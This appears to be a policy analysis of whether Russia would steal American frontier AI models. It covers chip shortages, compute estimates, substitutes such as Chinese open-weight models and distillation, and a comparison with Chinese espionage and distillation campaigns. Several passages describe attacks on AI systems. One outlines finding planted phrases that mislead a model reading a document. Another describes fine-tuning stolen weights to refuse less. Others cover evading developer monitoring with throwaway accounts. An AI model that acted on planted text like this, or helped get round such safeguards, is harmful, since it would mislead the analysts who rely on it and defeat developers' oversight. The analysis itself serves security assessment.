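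Russia's lag in AI is probably longer than six months. DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Sber added a reasoning mode to GigaChat Ultra in March 2026, 14 months later, and published a reasoning model for anyone to download in September 2026, 20 months after DeepSeek's. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), relaying Sber's announcement, presents the ability to work as an agent as something the world's leading models already had and a Russian model has now gained. Features are a crude measure of the lag, since a company can add one late and still do it well.

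Yandex, Russia's main search company, is the other large developer. Its Alice AI was one of the models Putin saw at the 2025 conference. In February 2025, Yandex said it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a Chinese model, Qwen. T-Bank, an online bank, also built its T-pro 2.0 on a Qwen model, Qwen 3, and published it in July 2025. Sber has described its September model as the only open Russian model with a reasoning mode, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026). That is true only if T-pro 2.0 doesn't count as Russian.

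Russian developers have taken foreign models that anyone can download and improved on them. They would need the same skill to use a stolen model.

### Where the chips come from

Russia can't make the advanced chips that frontier AI needs. According to the Tom's Hardware article *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, Russian customers spent 62.7 billion rubles (about $750 million) on AI chips and cards in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has committed $5.6 billion this year to a single type of Huawei chip, about seven times what the whole Russian market spent on all AI chips and cards in 2025.

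Nvidia makes around 84 percent of the AI cards sold in Russia. They arrive through middlemen in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India, who charge a premium. But that share is by number of cards, and the most popular model is the RTX 4060, a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory. A large language model would have to be spread over more than a hundred of these, and they exchange data too slowly for that to work well. The figure shows that Nvidia cards reach Russia despite sanctions, but it is weak evidence of how many data-centre chips Russia has.

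Sberbank currently runs on a mixture of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and some Russian hardware that isn't yet good enough for frontier work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref said the bank wants to switch to Chinese chips (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba want the same chips, and Huawei didn't expect to ship its new training chip, the Ascend 950DT, until the last quarter of 2026.

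The shortage had not eased by the end of the year. CNews' November review *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* refers to a real "microchip hunger" among Russian companies. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that complete systems with Chinese chips may reach Russia in 2027, though people in the industry don't yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale. Running models on other chips looks easier than training on them. T1, a Russian technology company, said in November that it had tried more than 20 models on alternatives to Nvidia and that running costs could fall severalfold, according to CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026).

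Electricity is much less of a problem. Putin said at the 2025 conference that Russia's growing nuclear industry would let it keep expanding its computing power, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. In World Finance's *Russia's other AI war*, Samuel Bendett, an adviser to the Russia programme at CNA, an American research organisation, says that Russia has a strong pool of engineers and mathematicians but that "hardware has always been the weakness". KCSI is more pessimistic about the workforce, pointing to emigration and corruption. But Sber's and Yandex's models suggest that enough good engineers have stayed to work with a stolen model.

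### The army and the security services

Russia's armed forces get priority for the available hardware. Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reports that Putin discussed AI for national security and defence with the permanent members of his Security Council in December 2025, and that he had earlier named AI as one of the main areas of the state armament programme. Allen Maggard of C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's defence industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons, but that its civilian technology companies can't.

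Much of this military AI would gain nothing from a frontier model. Bendett says Russian military applications depend on Nvidia chips and on hardware such as the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A Raspberry Pi can help steer a drone towards a vehicle, but it couldn't hold even a hundredth of a frontier model.

Systems that help officers interpret information are a more likely use. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) describes a Russian radar institute's plan for an AI system to monitor the Black Sea. The system would combine open and secret sources as they came in and alert the military to anything unusual. A good language model could help by comparing radio intercepts and reports with radar data. But the institute gave no date for putting the system into service and may not manage to build it.

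The FSB has shown how such a plan can fail. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) draws on documents that hackers took from Micord, a small technology company in Kazan. Micord was building a system called PAUK ("spider") for the FSB department that protects the constitutional order and has a record of watching opposition figures. A program would collect reports from news sites and Telegram channels, and officers would sort them for FSB leaders' daily briefings. Officers could also question a chatbot, which would search the reports and secret material and might answer with a person's date of birth, phone number and licence plate.

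The FSB planned to start the system with 30 users and perhaps expand to 400. To train and test it, the FSB gave Micord briefings from January 2024 to June 2025. Micord stopped work in the autumn of 2025 without delivering a working system.

Micord, a contractor for the FSB, Russia's largest security service, had planned to use Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download in July 2023. By 2025 much better models were free, including Chinese ones, so if Micord was still planning around Llama 2, it was not held back by the lack of a secret American model. It couldn't fit a model to the FSB's files and get the whole system working, and stolen weights would have been harder to fit because they come without instructions.

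PAUK is the most detailed public example of a Russian service trying to adopt a language model, but it is only one project, and it became public because a contractor with poor security lost its files. A competent contractor's successful system might never leak. PAUK was also for domestic surveillance, which isn't the SVR's job, and the SVR's hackers clearly have better technical skills than Micord had.

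### Running a stolen model and training the next one

A stolen model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would need roughly 1,000 gigabytes of memory to hold them. A good server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. The model would just fit on one such server, with a little room left for the conversations in progress, and would fit comfortably on two. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which have 144 gigabytes each, would also be enough.

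Russia could easily get sixteen chips, even at smugglers' prices. Sber published a model with 702 billion parameters in November 2025, so it must already have machines that can run a model close to this size.

One server could be enough for the 400 users that the FSB hoped for. If it produced 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for all users together, it would produce 86.4 million a day, or 216,000 per user. That is about 160,000 words each, more than an analyst could read. Hackers running dozens of agents would use far more, but they could buy a few more servers. A chatbot for the whole Russian public would need many more.

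Training a comparable model from scratch is much harder. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Suppose this one uses 100 billion, and that its makers train it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A modern chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁷. The training would take 4.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 520 days.

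Russia could do this. In 2021 Yandex had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip is about a third as fast as those in the example, so training would take about 440 days if Yandex used the supercomputers for nothing else. But a model that took that long to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. The training time alone would be longer than Gref's own estimate of how far Russia lags behind the United States.

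The calculation also covers only the final run. Before it, a developer tests many designs on smaller models to find out which are worth the expense. Gref considers the number of these experiments a main factor in how fast a developer improves, and says Chinese companies can run far more of them at once than Russian ones.

Adapting a stolen model takes much less computation than training a replacement. Engineers might train it further on 10 billion tokens to make it better at Russian military language or less likely to refuse requests. That takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 33 hours on 128 chips. They would need more than one or two servers because training keeps several extra numbers in memory for every parameter. Russia could therefore run a stolen frontier model for its services and armed forces and adapt it to their needs. But it couldn't easily turn the stolen model into a better one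 or keep up with the developers' new releases, so it would have to steal again to do either.

The example leaves out that the thief would also need to know the model's structure and have software to run it. The developer may have written that software for Google's or Amazon's chips, which Russia doesn't have. Good engineers could write a replacement in weeks or months, but it might be slower than the original, and each month spent writing it would leave less time to use the model before it became outdated.

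### Whether weakness leads to theft

The example supports KCSI's argument on one point, since running a model takes much less hardware than training it. This is also the main difference from the Soviet case, where a stolen chip design was useless without a factory to make the chip, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product.

But the argument shows only that Russia needs to get models from abroad, not that it needs to steal them. KCSI partly concedes this when it writes that sanctions "cannot prevent exploitation of openly available systems". In the known cases, Russians used models they could rent or download, although attempts to steal models may have stayed secret.

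A shortage of chips would limit Russia's use of some kinds of stolen AI technology more than others. The argument that Russia lacks the capacity to use what it steals does not account for this difference. Model weights can be run on a few servers, and a report on what an unreleased model can do takes no chips to use. The shortage should matter most for training methods, because using them means training a model.

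Russia's chip shortage limits its use of stolen methods but also makes them more valuable, because better methods make up for some of the missing chips. A frontier developer's records of its experiments might be even more useful, since a Russian team could use the results of experiments that it lacks the chips to run. For a developer in Sber's position, these records would address its stated problem more directly than anything else in an AI company.

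It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to Russia. A design that works on 50,000 chips may bring no benefit on 1,000. Chinese developers, like Russian ones, have to economise on chips, and they publish many of their methods. Sber would probably learn more per page from DeepSeek's papers than from OpenAI's notes, though the notes would contain things DeepSeek doesn't know.

Russian industry also has limited reason to use stolen weights. Sber lets anyone download its best model for free. If GigaChat contained a copied American model, the original developer could download it, compare the two, and publicly discredit Sber's claim to have a sovereign model. It would be safer to use a stolen model inside a government building, where no outsider could examine it. The commercial gain would also be modest. IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*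 cites a forecast that Russia's entire generative AI market would reach 23.4 billion rubles, about $280 million, by the end of 2025.

### What Russia can get without stealing

Russia has three main substitutes for a stolen model, besides its own.

| Substitute | What it provides | What it lacks compared with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | Private use, no risk of a ban, freedom to change the model | About six months of progress, by Gref's estimate |
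| Accounts under false identities | The best public models, always up to date, with no hardware to buy | Secrecy from the developer, freedom from its filters, any say over when it ends |
| Distillation | Some of a frontier model's abilities in a model that Russia controls | Abilities that the questions didn't cover, and usually some quality |

Chinese open-weight models are the closest equivalent to stolen weights, and Russia can use them without committing a crime or risking an agent. If Gref's estimates of the gaps are right, stealing a model that an American company has already released would put Russia about six months ahead of what it could download for free. If Russian engineers then took three months to get the model running, that lead would shrink to three months.

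Depending on China has its own risks. Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, or Beijing could make them stop, and Russia would have no recourse. A Chinese model also reflects foreign values and might contain hidden behaviour, so it fails Putin's test of sovereignty just as an American one does. But Russia already depends on China for most of its imported electronics, and Yandex and T-Bank have used Chinese models despite these risks.

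An account under a false name gives access to better models than those available for free. The hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard used Claude this way. They could have run a free Chinese model on their own machines, where nobody would have watched them. Instead they let an American company see their work, perhaps because Claude did it better or because renting saved them the trouble of running their own servers. If quality was the reason, some hackers will take a serious risk to use a model a few months ahead of the free ones, and they would highly value a private copy of a frontier model.

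Developers can make it harder for Russian hackers to use their models but can't stop them. KCSI describes Russian hackers who opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single conversation about one small improvement to their code, so that no account showed the whole project. This method is tedious for a person and would be close to useless for agents that work for hours, so throwaway accounts will become less useful as hackers get closer to handing whole operations to AI.

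Russia would keep a model it trained through distillation. Suppose Russian engineers ask a frontier model a million questions and get answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in total. At $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $50,000. Using them to train a model the size of the one in the earlier example would take about six and a half hours on 128 chips. The hard parts would be asking a million questions without the developer noticing and choosing questions that bring out the abilities Russia wants. A model also learns to imitate answers more readily than to solve new problems.

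Russia may not need to distill American models itself. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. If the accused companies publish the weights of the resulting models, Russia can download them and gain some of the benefit, while the Chinese companies will have paid for the American models' answers and taken the blame.

### What only theft would supply

Together these substitutes cover most ordinary uses of AI. Anyone arguing that the SVR would steal from a frontier developer has to point to something that none of them provides.

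One possible target for theft is a model that the public can't use, especially one that is good at hacking. False identities are of little help when a developer chooses its users one by one, and distillation also requires access to the model. The stolen model might be useful for 6 to 12 months, based on Anthropic's estimate of how soon other companies could match its Mythos-class models. Its users would be Russian hackers, including the SVR's own, and they would need only a few servers. This use of stolen weights best fits Russia's resources.

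A copy of the exact model that American agencies use would also have no substitute. With the weights, Russian engineers could privately test millions of inputs to find some that mislead the model, such as a phrase that makes it overlook the rest of a document. They could then plant those phrases where American analysts' software would read them. However, the agencies may use altered versions, and they replace their models often, so a flaw might be gone within months. Inputs that mislead one model also sometimes mislead another, so a patient team could find some with a Chinese model and try them out.

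A developer's experiment records are a third thing that Russia can't download. Sber could use them as far as its chips allow, but it couldn't tell its own engineers how it knew which designs would fail.

A developer also holds secrets about governments, spies and its own plans that progress in open-weight AI will never make freely available. As free models improve, Russia has less reason to steal an American one, but these secrets will keep their value and probably become more valuable as developers become more important to the US government.

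## How Russia's priorities compare with China's

China is often said to want the technology and Russia the secrets. China does have more use for the technology, since it has several companies training models close to the frontier, more chips than Russia, and far more customers. The public record of Chinese attempts on American AI developers is also much longer than the Russian one. But companies and individuals were behind most of the Chinese attempts, so comparing them with the record of the SVR, a spy service, can be misleading.

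### The Google engineer and the emails to OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models, including its own chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

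In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

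Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a state "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power. They also said he meant to help two Chinese government-controlled entities. Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In his view, the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling describes the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

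The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as the start-up programme that had given it seed money and three related companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do" with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

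Ding could raise money on designs for a data centre because China has investors, engineers and a chip industry that might build it. A Russian engineer with the same files would have had trouble finding anyone who could build from them.

The best evidence that Chinese spies have tried to get into a frontier developer comes from 2024. A group called SweetSpecter sent infected emails to the work and personal addresses of some OpenAI employees, pretending to be ChatGPT users who needed help. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the company's security systems blocked the emails before they reached the work inboxes. OpenAI calls the group "a suspected China-based adversary", a description that doesn't link it to any Chinese agency. China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of hacking, as Bloomberg (2024) noted.

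The security company Proofpoint, which also investigated, found that the hackers had approached fewer than ten people, all connected with one American AI organisation. It thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. That is reasonable given who was targeted, but the hackers might also have wanted information about OpenAI's dealings with Washington. According to OpenAI, the group had previously focused on political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. So hackers with a record of political spying had turned to an AI company by 2024, and the SVR's hackers could do the same.

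Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group used Anthropic's product but did not target the company, and the same was true of the hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard.

### The distillation campaigns

Most of the known Chinese copying from frontier developers is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to figures on Euronext. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April through about 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

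Anthropic gave much larger figures in September. The daily averages below are simple divisions of its totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
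| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no count for either. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and probably collected the exchanges.

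At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. People couldn't type that much, so software must have sent the prompts. The whole campaign used more accounts, since one of its two main pools had nearly 5,000. The reason Alibaba's total rose from 29 million to 151 million is less clear. The two periods overlap by about two months, so either the campaign was extremely busy in July or Anthropic had since found accounts it missed in June.

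The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning transcripts. A model trained on these can learn how to solve a problem as well as the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba trained three versions of its Qwen models on the transcripts and also used Claude to help with its AI research. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", a much firmer judgement than the "consistent with" it used for Midnight Blizzard.

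These figures come from a competitor that was seeking help from Washington at the time. They also measure how much the companies asked and don't show how much their models improved.

The replies so far address only part of the accusation. Alibaba had not responded to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published its article on the dispute. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused in September. Tian said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and copying without permission.

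Moonshot's case became a dispute between governments in July, when the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Outside researchers complained of a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

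Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and Moonshot's K3 on 15 July. In a post quoted in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he joked that distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. The dates make the claim about Fable harder to believe, although a company could add some distilled material at the end of training. This objection doesn't rebut Anthropic's September accusation, which covers three months and mostly concerns Opus, an older family of models.

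### Companies and the Chinese state

Anthropic attributes the distillation to companies and doesn't say that the Chinese government ordered it. The government could probably get the results. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company. But this shows only that the state could benefit from the copying, as it would anyway if the companies' models improved.

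Moonshot's and DeepSeek's conduct suggests that the security services were not supervising them. Moonshot secretly passed users' conversations to Claude, including those of a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's armed forces. The user was analysing video of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's police. A government running these campaigns would be unlikely to have let the two firms send its surveillance data to an American company.

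Private and state theft are harder to separate in some other cases. A US court found Hao Zhang guilty of economic espionage over technology from the chip company Avago. He had worked with a Chinese state university, but the U.S. Department of Justice says he also filed patents in his own name. According to the department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*, Ji Wang stole defence research to start a business in China. Both men sought private gain, but their convictions required that they intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

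This can happen because the Chinese state publishes which technologies it wants. Project 863, launched in 1986, listed information technology, new materials and other fields in which China meant to catch up. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then led US counterintelligence, says the project also provided money and guidance for secretly acquiring American technology. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Anyone who reads such a plan can guess what the state will pay for and try to get it without instructions from an intelligence officer. In the Soviet Union, a ministry had to put an item on a list before the KGB went looking for it.

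The table keeps Chinese companies apart from China's services for this reason. Much of what it says about motives is inference.

| | Chinese companies and founders | China's spy services | Russia's spy services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement | Managers, guided by the market and state plans | Communist Party leaders, ministries, armed forces | The president, ministries, arms industry |
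| Who would use the result | Their own engineers | Leaders, armed forces, state industry | Leaders, armed forces, the services' own hackers |
| Most useful holdings | Reasoning transcripts, training methods, data-centre designs | The same technology, plus government correspondence and users' data | Government correspondence, reports on unreleased models, files on misuse, models good at hacking |
| Known attempts on AI developers | Distillation by seven companies; Ding's theft | The emails to OpenAI staff, if SweetSpecter works for the state | None confirmed |
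| Likely routes | Fake accounts, resellers, hiring | Hackers, recruited employees | Hackers, recruited employees, illegals |
| Main restraints | Sanctions, loss of American chips and models | Damage to trade and to Chinese companies | The war's demands on officers, expulsions, few uses for some of the technology |

China and Russia behave differently partly because different things restrain them. A Chinese company that wants foreign investors and American chips has a lot to lose from sanctions like those on Zhisuan. The same penalty would do little to deter Russia, because the United States has already sanctioned so many Russian companies. Russia holds back mainly because it needs its spies elsewhere and would gain less from the technology than China would, and the United States can do little to strengthen either restraint.

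### Testing the summary

Official assessments have sometimes treated Russia, like China, as a major collector of technology and not only of secrets. In 2011 the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive called Chinese actors "the world's most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage", but it named both China and Russia as the most aggressive collectors of US economic information and technology. It expected both to continue because they wanted economic, strategic and military parity with the United States. It thought Russia was also trying to become less dependent on natural resources.

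According to the same assessment, Moscow had tasked the ten SVR illegals arrested in 2010 with collecting economic and technology information. This is compatible with the decrypted message that described their main mission as making contacts in policymaking circles, since they could also have had other tasks. The assessment was about economic espionage, so it naturally covered that part of the illegals' work without comparing it with political spying.

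More recent American statements fit the summary better. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 says that China has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It calls Russia's hackers a persistent counterintelligence and cyber attack threat and says they have repeatedly broken into sensitive targets. In 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. There is no known equivalent for Russia.

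European officials, by contrast, warned in 2026 about Russia's efforts to acquire technology. They worry most about machine tools and weapons parts, which their countries make and the Russian army needs. American officials worry about US-made AI models that Chinese companies can use, so what officials say about each adversary depends partly on what their own country has to lose.

The main problem with the summary is China's record of political espionage. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers whom officials linked to China had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2023 a Chinese group read the email of the US commerce secretary and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department, shortly before the secretary of state visited Beijing. The group exploited a weakness at Microsoft, which the SVR's hackers broke into later that year.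 In 2024 Chinese hackers who had broken into American telephone companies targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during their election campaign.

China's services also share the SVR's counterintelligence motive. The hackers inside the telephone companies got into the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, which could show whom the FBI was listening to. In 2010 Google accused Chinese hackers of stealing source code, a charge that Beijing denies. Three years later *The Washington Post* reported that the hackers had also reached a database of surveillance orders, so a theft that had looked like technology espionage may partly have been an attempt to learn which Chinese agents the United States had discovered.

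Chinese intelligence officers buy military secrets too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years* reports that the sailor Jinchao Wei sold one of them defence information for $12,000. Two other men received 30-month sentences in October 2026 in a case about attempts to recruit American military personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case*.

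The summary also has exceptions on the Russian side. The SVR officer expelled from The Hague was paying engineers for information on subjects including AI, and the hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard stole a drone vision kit.

The summary does have some support as a statement about averages, though. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has listed 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The aim was commercial technology in 54 percent of them, military technology in 29 percent, and information about civilian agencies or politicians in 17 percent. Most of the 84 Russian hacking incidents counted by the Council on Foreign Relations targeted government bodies and the think tanks that advise them. The two lists aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese one includes human spies and the Russian one covers only hacking.

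More accurately, both countries' services want secrets and technology, and China also has companies that take technology for themselves. An AI developer might have to protect its training methods from a Chinese competitor and its correspondence with the Pentagon from both governments. The summary is most misleading if it convinces a developer that Chinese spies don't want that correspondence.

### Why there are more Chinese cases

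Of the seven cases that US courts decided under the Economic Espionage Act in fiscal year 2010, six were linked to China, according to the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive. China may give economic espionage a higher priority than Russia does, but China's size and differences in how often each country's spying is detected could explain much of the gap.

China's economy is about eight times as large as Russia's. If theft were proportional to the size of the economy, there would be about eight Chinese cases for every Russian one, even if both countries gave technology the same priority. If a Chinese theft were also twice as likely to come to light, the expected ratio of known cases would be 16 to 1. Size matters even more in AI. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distillation, while Russia has only two large AI developers, and they can build on Chinese open-weight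 models instead of distilling.

Chinese thefts are probably easier to detect. People running a distillation campaign have to send their questions to the developer, which keeps records of them, whereas stealing emails may leave no obvious trace. Ding worked in California, where the FBI could arrest him, and he had told investors what he planned to do.

American investigators have also looked harder for Chinese cases than for Russian ones. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme called the China Initiative, and it had no equivalent for Russia. One defendant was Anming Hu, a scientist accused of hiding from NASA his work in China. A judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. Hu's lawyer told Times Higher Education (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*) that a directive to find Chinese espionage had driven the FBI. The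 lawyer had an interest in saying this, but a programme aimed at one country will tend to find more cases involving that country, including some that aren't real.

The number of cases is therefore weak evidence that China gives AI technology a higher priority than Russia does. Each country's ability to use stolen technology is stronger evidence. Chinese developers have the chips and staff to turn a stolen method into a product within months, and their government has made leadership in AI a national goal. Russia has announced a similar ambition but could use much less of what it might steal.

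### Whether the two countries share what they steal

Russia could benefit from Chinese thefts, or trade China stolen material it can't use itself. If the SVR stole a training method that needed 50,000 chips, a Chinese developer might value it far more than Sber would. Moscow could ask for chips or drone parts in return.

There is no public case of Russia and China exchanging stolen AI technology, and evidence of wider intelligence cooperation is also limited. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said that China was giving Russia satellite intelligence for missile strikes. The Kremlin denied it, and Ukraine had an obvious interest in making the claim. Even if the claim is true, the two countries may be less willing to share stolen files, which, unlike satellite images, can reveal a human source or a way into somebody's network.

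There is better evidence that the two countries spy on each other. In 2015 they agreed not to hack each other, but in 2022 the security company Check Point reported that Chinese hackers had targeted research institutes belonging to Rostec, Russia's state defence group. In June 2025 *The New York Times* published details of an internal FSB document that calls China "the enemy" and warns that Chinese spies are trying to recruit Russian scientists. The FSB's job is to be suspicious, so it may exaggerate the danger. But a service that distrusts China this much would be reluctant to show Chinese officers what it had stolen and how it had done so.

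Commercial ties between the two countries can also expose secrets by accident. Anthropic found requests from an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry among the conversations that DeepSeek passed to Claude. The requests included working login details for a Russian government database, which therefore reached an American company even though the operator presumably thought a Chinese model was safer than an American one.

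Selling a stolen method to China would also strengthen a partner Russia already depends on, and Russia could sell the method only while it was still new. An exchange is most plausible for information that both governments need and neither can easily use against the other, such as a report on what the Pentagon's newest models can do.
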